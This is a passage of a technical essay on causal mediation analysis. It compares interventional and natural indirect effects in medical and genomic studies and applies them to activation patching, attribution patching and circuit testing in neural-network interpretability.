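Medical researchers who doubt cross-world independence can estimate an interventional effect, which doesn't require that assumption. This effect is defined by giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from the values found in a group, so researchers don't need to know what a particular person's mediator would have been under the other treatment.

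Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, traces the idea to Robins in 2003 and the most widely used version to VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins in 2014. Let G(a′) be a random draw from the values of M(a′) among people with the same measured characteristics, C. Averaged over people, the effects are:

interventional direct effect = Y(a, G(a′)) − Y(a′, G(a′))

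interventional indirect effect = Y(a, G(a)) − Y(a, G(a′))

In the knee surgery example, the mediation formula gave 55, but the correct natural outcome was 60. The formula's 55 is the correct interventional outcome, the one we would see if everyone had surgery and then received a walking speed drawn from the speeds without surgery.

The indirect effects differ too. Half of the patients walk slowly if everyone has surgery, and half do if no one has it, so the distribution of speeds is the same and the interventional indirect effect is 55 − 55 = 0. The total indirect effect is 55 − 60 = −5, because surgery slows half of the patients without the gene, and each patient it slows loses 20 points.

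### Which assumptions remain

Interventional effects do not require cross-world independence, but they still require positivity and the absence of ordinary unmeasured confounding. They allow treatment-induced confounders as long as researchers measure them. If L is such a confounder, then within each level of C:

E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σₘ Σₗ E(Y | a, l, m) × P(l | a) × P(m | a′)

L has its distribution under a, and we draw the mediator from its distribution under a′. Because the draw doesn't depend on each person's L, we don't need to know which values of L the same person would have under both treatments.

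One drawback is that the direct and indirect effects add up to Y(a, G(a)) − Y(a′, G(a′)), which may not equal the total effect, because a random draw can separate a person's mediator from other traits of that person that affect the outcome.

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that natural effects divide an observed total effect, whereas interventional effects describe a shift in the mediator's distribution. Researchers are sometimes interested in the shift itself. For example, *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* examines how much less common gestational diabetes would be if women who had suffered adversity as children had the same distribution of body mass index as women who had suffered little. A health service could use the answer without knowing whether body mass index mediates the effect of adversity in any particular woman.

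### Many mediators in an unknown order

With several mediators, we have to decide whether to draw their values together, copying them all from one person, or separately, possibly taking each from a different person.

Suppose two mediators are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The mediators always match with the treatment and are independent without it. Drawing them jointly gives an average outcome of 1 with the treatment and 0.5 without it, so the effect is 0.5. Drawing them separately gives an average of 0.5 in both cases. Neither mediator has an effect of its own, because the treatment changes only the dependence between them.

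*Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) includes a separate term for the indirect effect through the mediators' mutual dependence. To define the effect through each mediator, the paper holds the mediators listed before it at one treatment level and those listed after it at the other, so the effect can depend on the order of the list.

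Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020) remove this dependence in *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown*. They draw one mediator at a time from its distribution under treatment, draw all the others from their distributions under the baseline, and hold the treatment itself at the baseline. The separate effects and the effect of the mediators' mutual dependence then need not add up to the joint effect, and the difference is a further remainder due to interactions.

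They don't need to know which mediators affect which. If M₁ affects M₃, the effect through M₃ includes whatever reaches it through M₁. In a randomised study with enough data, the estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the treatment, all the mediators and the covariates.
2. Draw mediator values by copying them from randomly chosen people in the appropriate treatment groups.
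3. Put these values into the model, and average the predictions over many draws and over everyone in the study.

As an illustration, Loh and colleagues used data on 490 patients with an aggressive brain cancer, of whom 44 died within three months. The treatment was a high or low level of a small RNA molecule, miR-223, and the mediators were the activity levels of 1,220 genes. Because there were more genes than patients, they could not fit a single model that included all the genes. Instead, they chose which other genes and covariates to adjust for, separately for each gene, using penalised regressions, which set weak coefficients to zero.

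The largest effect was for the gene PIK3CD. By the paper's definition, giving patients with low miR-223 the PIK3CD levels of patients with high miR-223 would multiply the odds of early death by about 1.85 (95% interval 1.20 to 2.61).

Of the 1,220 genes, 38 had intervals that excluded zero. If no gene mediated anything and the intervals were accurate, we would expect about 61 to exclude zero by chance, so the list is weak evidence that any one gene is a mediator. Loh and colleagues draw no biological conclusions from it, partly because they adjusted only for age, gender and ethnicity.

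### An indirect effect that nobody has

Miles argues that an indirect effect should be zero if no individual has one. Interventional effects can be nonzero even then. Suppose a drug raises Ann's blood pressure, but her arteries are so healthy that the rise does her no harm. The drug does not change Bob's blood pressure, but high blood pressure would give him a stroke.

| Person | Change in pressure from the drug | Effect of high pressure on strokes | Individual indirect effect |
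|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The drug causes no strokes. But if we draw each person's pressure from the pressures of people on the drug, Bob has a 50% chance of getting Ann's high pressure and having a stroke, so the average risk is 25%. If we draw from people not on the drug, the risk is zero, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. Miles proves that in examples of this kind the effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

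For a mediator with two values, we can write the difference exactly. Let ΔM be the change in a person's mediator and β the mediator's effect on that person's outcome under treatment. Then, if everyone has the same C:

natural (total) indirect effect = average of (ΔM × β)

interventional indirect effect = (average of ΔM) × (average of β)

The natural indirect effect minus the interventional one is the covariance of ΔM and β. For Ann and Bob it is −0.25, because the person whose mediator changes is the one whose outcome doesn't depend on it. If we knew whose arteries were healthy and drew each person's pressure only from people with the same artery health, the covariance within each group would be zero, and so would the interventional effect.

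VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such a case in 2017 and called it extremely unusual, because it requires that nobody whose mediator responds to the treatment is also affected by the mediator. Miles answers that ruling this out is an extra assumption, which still does not guarantee that the interventional effect has the right sign. Suppose the drug raises Carol's pressure, which for her prevents a stroke, and that Bob has a twin who responds exactly as he does. The natural indirect effect for Carol and the twins is −1/3, since only Carol is affected, but the interventional effect is 1/3 × 1/3 = +1/9.

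The two effects are equal if the treatment and mediator do not interact, on average, among people with the same C and the same M(a′). But researchers can also estimate the natural effect under this condition and most of the others that Miles finds, so the interventional effect offers no clear advantage in those cases. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts the objection and proposes a different family of interventions to avoid it.

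Another reply is that interventional effects are still worth knowing as long as nobody calls them mediation. Miles largely agrees. In a study of whether taking pills regularly mediates the difference between two HIV treatments, the estimated interventional effect was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. If 0.0014 were the exact effect, it would mean that treatment fails 0.14 percentage points more often under one distribution of pill-taking than under the other. Miles points out that even this would not be evidence of mediation in any patient.

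### Replacement values as distributions

In a neural network, patching activations computes natural effects directly, so researchers don't need interventional effects as a substitute. But they often use something close to interventional effects, because they replace activations with values that don't come from the paired input. When they choose a kind of replacement, they choose a distribution for the mediator.

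| Replacement | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Paired activation | the component's value on the other input of the pair |
| Resampled activation | its value on a randomly chosen prompt |
| Mean activation | always its average over a set of prompts |
| Zero | always zero |
| Optimised constant | always the constant that damages the model least |

Li and Janson proposed the last of these in 2024 under the name "optimal ablation".

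Miles's objection applies to resampling. Suppose a head's output changes only in one kind of prompt, where later layers don't use it, and affects the model's output only in another kind, where it never changes. Resampling across both kinds will then give the head an effect that it has in no actual pair of inputs. Resampling within each kind of prompt removes this problem, and so does using the head's output on the paired input.

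Resampling scores also usually start from the intact clean run, so they are not interventional indirect effects. Suppose the clean logit difference is 5. It falls to 2 if a name mover's output is replaced with its output on another clean prompt, where the head copied a different name, and to 1.5 if it is replaced with its output on a corrupted prompt. The resampling score is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, but the interventional indirect effect is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The other 3 comes from giving the model another prompt's name.

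A mean activation defines a natural effect only if some input in the comparison produces that value. An activation that is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0, which no prompt produces. Inserting 0 can have quite a different effect from the average effect of inserting values that prompts do produce. The table shows the average squared error for two rules that both give the correct output, 1, when nothing is replaced. Here c is the activation, and x is another signal that equals c before any replacement.

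| Replacement for c | Error if the output is c² | Error if the output is c × x |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled value | 0 | 2 |
| Mean, here also zero | 1 | 1 |
| Best constant | 0 | 1 |

With the first rule, the model's output does not depend on the sign of c, and resampling correctly shows this. Replacing c with its mean does damage only because the mean is an unnatural value. With the second rule, resampling does the most damage because it supplies the wrong sign half the time, which is worse than supplying no information.

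The best constant never gives a larger average error than resampling. A resampled value is a constant chosen at random without regard to the prompt, and the average error over many constants can't be below the smallest of those errors. The best constant is therefore a good choice for measuring how well a model could do without a component's information. But it depends on the measure of error and not on a baseline input, so we can't use it to work out what would have happened if the input had changed.

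Setting a component to a constant can mislead even when that value occurs naturally. Suppose the output is x × c, where x is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and c is 1 on both. Setting c to zero removes the input's whole effect on the output. But c mediates none of that effect, since patching c from one input to the other changes nothing. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect can mislead in the same way.

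A mean can still be useful for studying what many prompts have in common. To find heads that represent relations, *Causality ≠ Invariance* patches in each head's average output over many clean prompts. Averaging removes much of what is specific to the individual words, but it keeps anything the prompts share besides the relation, including their format.

The paper also adds up such averages for the heads with the largest effects and uses the sum to steer Llama 3.1 70B. When the model continued after "salty", the sum from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the sum from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A report should therefore describe the prompts behind a mean just as much as those behind a resampled value.

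### Drawing each component separately

Resampling several components raises the same choice between joint and separate draws. If ten heads all carry the same yes-or-no signal, and the two answers are equally common, ten separate draws will all agree with probability 1/512. Otherwise, the model receives a contradictory mixture, even if every draw comes from a clean prompt. Taking all ten outputs from one prompt keeps them consistent with each other, though they may still conflict with the rest of the model.

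The effects that Loh and colleagues define would also give a chain of heads different scores than activation patching does. Every mediator is set, so a head's effect includes everything that reaches the head, but only the part of its influence on the outcome that doesn't pass through another head. For example, the induction head L5H5 works largely through later heads, so it would lose most of its noising score, and the last heads in the chain would get the credit. This avoids counting the same signal twice, but a researcher who looked only at these scores would miss much of the circuit.

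### Adding a wrapper

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use interventional effects to train a network as well as to analyse it. They freeze a trained network and discard its output stage. A new encoder turns the network's last hidden layer into one vector for each of several human concepts, and a new attention head computes the output from these vectors alone. In their aircraft task, where one plane follows another, the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive".

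The wrapper learns to imitate expert outputs and match concept labels. Three additional penalties encourage absent concepts to have no effect, present concepts to reproduce the expert's output, and the effects of all concepts to be additive. The last penalty reduces interactions between concepts during training but does not measure them.

Rountree and colleagues prove that, given the input, the wrapper has no unmeasured confounding between mediator and outcome, but this is true of any deterministic network. The wrapper adds the restriction that the input can reach the output only through the concepts, so the direct effect is zero.

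To evaluate the wrapper, they compare similar inputs whose labels differ in one concept, such as "climb" and "dive". They switch the concept vectors from one input's values to the other's and average over all orders of switching, as in a Shapley value. The table shows how much of the effect passes through concepts that are present. For birds, they instead set one concept at a time to absent and do not use the causal penalties.

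| Task | Wrapper with causal penalties | Wrapper without them | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Car racing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird species | not used | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The earlier models recognised the concepts nearly as accurately, but in the first two tasks their percentages are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. Most of the improvement comes from the wrapper's design. The penalties add 6.4 and 2.3 points, and the 95% intervals with and without them overlap in both tasks.

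These percentages also leave out a residual term. The evaluation draws the vectors for different concepts from separately chosen inputs, which can break the dependence between them. Rountree and colleagues put the resulting difference in the residual, but each percentage is a concept's share of the summed sizes of the concept effects alone, so the percentages would add up to 100% however large the residual was.

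Zero is a more natural replacement here than in an ordinary network, because training pushes the vector of an absent concept towards zero. But two of the penalties start from a state where every vector is zero, which matches no input in the aircraft task because exactly two concepts are always present. A zeroed concept also keeps a positive attention weight, since exp(0) = 1, so it still reduces the weights of the other concepts.

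Rountree and colleagues say that every effect they report belongs to the wrapper, which has a new output stage, rather than to the original network. In car racing, the wrapper's error in reproducing the expert's actions was 0.0419, about 28 times that of the earlier concept model, although both could drive the track. Even a wrapper that imitated the original network perfectly could compute the same outputs differently. The original network might never use the information that the encoder labels "climb", just as a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To check, researchers could edit the frozen network's last hidden layer so that only the "climb" vector changes, then run the original output stage and see whether the plane's controls change.

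## Selecting and estimating effects among thousands of components

Some studies have far more candidate mediators than the 1,220 genes that Loh and colleagues analysed. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Testing High-Dimensional Mediation Effect with Arbitrary Exposure–Mediator Coefficients*, mention research on how early trauma affects adults' response to stress, where the candidates are hundreds of thousands of DNA methylation levels (measurements of chemical marks on the genome). Researchers can't set these levels in a person, so they have to estimate the effects from the variation they observe.

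### More mediators than people

Most methods for this problem use two linear models, shown here without covariates:

Mⱼ = αⱼA + error

Y = β₁M₁ + … + βₚMₚ + θA + error

As with balances, the effect through mediator j is the product αⱼβⱼ, and the products sum to the overall indirect effect. Each αⱼ is easy to estimate because it only requires regressing one mediator on the treatment, A. The βs are harder to estimate. If the number of mediators, p, exceeds the number of people, infinitely many sets of βs fit the data perfectly, so researchers need a further assumption to choose among them.

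Some researchers combine the mediators into a few uncorrelated weighted sums and treat each sum as one mediator. These sums are often hard to interpret, as Song, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bayesian Sparse Mediation Analysis with Targeted Penalization of Natural Indirect Effects*. Other researchers screen the mediators one at a time and keep those most strongly associated with the treatment or the outcome.

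A third option is penalised regression. The lasso, for example, minimises the squared prediction error plus a multiple of |β₁| + … + |βₚ|, which sets many βs to exactly zero. If the mediators are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every β towards zero by a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 0.1. A β of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a β of 0.05 becomes 0. If 100 mediators each have α = 1 and β = 0.05, the true overall effect is 5, but the lasso estimate is near zero.

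Bias correction uses the residuals, which still correlate with any mediator whose β the lasso has shrunk. In the example, adding this leftover correlation back to the estimates would restore 0.5 and 0.05. When mediators outnumber people, the correction is only approximate. Lin and colleagues' version lets the αs take any values but still assumes that most βs are zero.

This sparsity assumption is doubtful in biology, where many weak mediators may together carry a large effect. Lahiry, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models*, do not assume sparsity. They use a form of ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the βs and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. They then derive a correction for the shrinkage. They estimate the αs from one half of the sample and the βs from the other, so that the two sets of errors are independent. They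 swap the halves, repeat the analysis and average the results, which halves the variance in large samples. The method allows more mediators than people, but both models must be linear.

Bayesian methods put the assumption into a prior. Song and colleagues sort mediators into four groups, according to whether the treatment changes them and whether they affect the outcome. Suppose 10% of mediators respond to the treatment and 10% affect the outcome. Separate priors for the αs and βs imply that only 1% do both. With a joint prior, the estimate can rise to 10% if they are the same mediators. *Bayesian Variable Selection for High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also uses correlations between mediators. Its prior gives a mediator a higher probability of responding to the treatment if other mediators correlated with it respond. The paper applies this method to 298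 substances in the blood of 540 people, to find which ones link a Mediterranean diet to better health.

### A product that can be zero for different reasons

The product αⱼβⱼ is zero if αⱼ, βⱼ, or both are zero. The hypothesis that the product is zero is called a composite null hypothesis because it covers all three cases, and a test has to work in each of them. Suppose each estimated coefficient has an error of about 0.01. If αⱼ is 1 and βⱼ is 0, the estimated product has an error of about 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. If both are 0, the error is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Lin and colleagues show that earlier tests of the overall effect break down when all the coefficients are zero, because the estimate's standard deviation shrinks unusually fast. They keep the test valid by adding a small constant to the estimated variance.

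A simpler rule is to require both coefficients to be significant, here at the 5% level. The closed testing of gut bacteria also relies on this rule. If one coefficient is large and the other is zero, the rule gives a false positive 5% of the time. If both are zero and the two tests are independent, the rate is 0.25%. The rule is therefore much stricter than it needs to be in genome studies, where both coefficients are often zero.

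Patching avoids this problem because it measures a component's whole indirect effect as one number for each pair of inputs. There is no product to test, and the average over pairs has an ordinary standard error.

### Sparsity and parallel paths in a transformer

Exact patching does not require sparsity either, because researchers can measure one head's effect whatever the other heads do. Sparsity only affects how many components they have to examine or describe, and the evidence on that number is mixed. Vig and colleagues matched the effect of all 144 heads with 10 of them, but inneratom-ai needed about 286,000 neurons per token to preserve the predictions of the largest Gemma 3 model.

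Bae and colleagues also assume that the mediators act in parallel. Like balances, they may be correlated but may not cause one another. Transformers violate this assumption whenever one head feeds into another. Suppose the treatment raises M₁ by 1, M₁ raises M₂ by 1, M₂ raises the outcome by 1, and there are no other routes. Then α₁ and α₂ are both 1, but β₁ is 0, because M₁ doesn't affect the outcome when we hold M₂ fixed.

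| | M₁ | M₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of coefficients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising score | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The products αⱼβⱼ sum to the correct joint effect but, like the interventional effects of Loh and colleagues, do not attribute to M₁ its effect through M₂. Lahiry and colleagues acknowledge that αⱼβⱼ is natural within the linear model but is not generally the causal effect along a path.

These methods compensate for the lack of interventions, so they are of little use to a researcher who can set every activation. She is limited instead by computing time, because each exact score requires another forward pass.

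### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the scores together. Let Y(m) be the logit difference in the clean run when we set one component's activation to m, and let δ = M(a) − M(a′) be the change in that activation between the inputs. If Y is nearly a straight line between the two values, then:

Y(M(a′)) ≈ Y(M(a)) − ∇Y · δ

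total indirect effect = Y(M(a)) − Y(M(a′)) ≈ ∇Y · δ

The gradient ∇Y, measured in the clean run, is the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass computes it for every component. Taking the gradient in the corrupted run instead gives an estimate of the pure indirect effect.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts the passes for one pair of inputs. Its example of a large model is Chinchilla 70B with a 1,024-token prompt, and it counts each neuron once per token.

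| Components | Exact noising | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 146 forward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla | 2.7 billion forward | 2 forward, 1 backward |

At a thousand forward passes a second, exact noising of every neuron in Chinchilla would take a month.

The approximation fails where Y curves. In the earlier example, the output is z², the component adds 1 to z, and the bypass adds 3. The slope of z² is 8 in the clean run, where z is 4, and 0 in the corrupted run, where z is 0.

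| | Exact | From the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 16 − 9 = 7 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Denoising | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Interaction | 6 | 8 |

Each score is off by 1, which is half the second derivative multiplied by the square of the component's change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that in general the size of the error is ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ, where δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to that activation. The mediated interaction also comes from curvature, but it involves the change in the bypass as well. A component with no interaction can therefore still have an inaccurate gradient score. The table also shows that subtracting one gradient score from the other doesn't reliably estimate the interaction.

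### Where the gradient misleads

Kramár and colleagues identify saturated attention as one of two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 6, so the preferred token has a weight of 0.998. The softmax is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0025. If patching a key lowers the difference by 8, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient-based estimate of the fall is 0.02. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together.

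The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 9.5 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the 9.5 by 5%, the estimated effect is only 0.025. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results.

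They then patch the highest-scoring components exactly, which removes false positives. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to look for any they missed.

### How accurate the scores are

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using the log probability of the correct token as the outcome. They computed the average error for the five components with the largest effects and divided it by the range of the exact scores. They also tested two kinds of correction. The first, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the z² example, the average slope between 3 and 4 is 7, which gives the exact change from 9 to 16. The second, a curvature correction, adds an estimate of ½δᵀHδ in one or several steps.

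| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, 1 step | Curvature, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

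Across all 14 combinations, the uncorrected error ranged from 7% to 69%. A single-step correction can overshoot when the activation changes a lot, as it did in Pythia. On factual questions, large errors remained after every correction. The two multi-step methods agreed closely on these questions, which suggests that something besides curvature contributes to the error.

Attribution patching is better at identifying the important attention heads than at estimating their effects. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2, it found 19 of the top 20 heads. It missed L4H11, which it ranked 27th instead of 7th because it underestimated that head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

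Researchers must compute both corrections separately for each component, so by Zhang and Wang's count the single-step correction takes two backward passes per head and ten-step integrated gradients take ten. An exact patch takes one forward pass per head. For whole heads, patching the doubtful ones exactly would take less computation and leave no error in their estimates.

On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors for many neurons have the same sign. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, therefore patch a small representative sample of neurons exactly and shift all the unmeasured scores by the sample's median error. They use the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest scores.

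In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this method with 256 exact patches per layer reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time only on the largest scores. The remaining error was about 1% of the summed effects. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

The sample used to calculate the shift has to be representative. Using the neurons with the largest scores instead raised the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections carried over from earlier prompts had a similar problem, since they had been measured mainly on components with large scores. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but increased it by 52% on indirect objects in one model.

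### Variation between prompts

Exact patching gives the same score for the same pair of inputs, but scores differ between pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs is larger than its average. For the name mover L10H0, for example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues report an average of 0.821, with a 95% interval of ±0.065 over 1,000 pairs. The half-width is 1.96 × SD/√1000, so the standard deviation is 1.05. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, inserting the head's clean output makes the answer worse in about a fifth of the pairs.

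A study with only 20 pairs would have an interval of about ±0.46 for this head. But even 1,000 pairs may provide less information than their number suggests, because the sentences come from only 15 templates. The interval assumes that the pairs are independent, which is reasonable for a claim about those templates, but researchers should resample whole templates if they want to make a claim about new ones. If the scores come from attribution patching, more prompts won't remove the approximation error.

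*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean for exact scores, but often larger than the mean for gradient estimates.

They then studied whole circuits in three models by resampling the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeating the search each time. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections means about 72 in common. The index was 0.790 with newly drawn datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data but gave less overlap, so 0.561 may exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a replication.

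Changing the search method sometimes produced circuits with almost no overlap. But on the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Because these circuits describe the model poorly, it's less surprising that they differ from one another.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this overlap for at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. An interval for each score would also be useful, because a low overlap may come from many connections having scores close to the cutoff.

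### Choosing components and testing them

Researchers who select the components with the largest scores and then report those same scores will tend to overstate the components' effects. Suppose all 144 heads have a true average effect of zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The largest of the 144 estimates will be about 0.26 on average, but the selected head's estimated effect on new prompts would average zero. Medical researchers have to divide a fixed sample to get separate data for selection and estimation, but for many tasks interpretability researchers can generate more prompts.

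Testing many components also produces false positives, as it may have done with the genes Loh and colleagues studied. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 144 heads, an estimate must be about 3.6 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 2. With GPT-2 small's 9,504 connections between heads, it must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero.

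Bae and colleagues instead limit the expected share of false positives among the mediators they select. If three mediators have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 of being real, selecting all three gives an expected false share of (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20)/3, or about 9%. Selecting only the two most probable reduces it to 3%, which is below the usual limit of 5%.

Both corrections also work for networks, but testing the hypothesis of zero effect makes less sense there. Most DNA marks may have nothing to do with a given disease, whereas nearly every head has some influence on the output, and with enough prompts, any influence becomes statistically significant. For example, head L2H2 has a noising score of 0.059 ± 0.007, which is more than 16 standard errors from zero but under 2% of the total effect. Testing whether a head's effect exceeds some minimum, such as 5% of the total, would be more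 useful.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) look for unnecessary connections in a circuit by first estimating how much removing a connection that doesn't matter changes the output. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record the change in output, repeating this to build a distribution. They then test each original connection against this distribution rather than against zero, with a Bonferroni correction.

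They applied this minimality test and two others to six published circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are each equally likely to outperform the other on an example. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its normal performance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
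| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues found that the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were not minimal. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the first and about half of those in the second with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. Both circuits still matched the model much better than random circuits did.

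A pass is harder to interpret. A circuit passes each test when the data do not provide enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the examples and far too low on the other half would pass.
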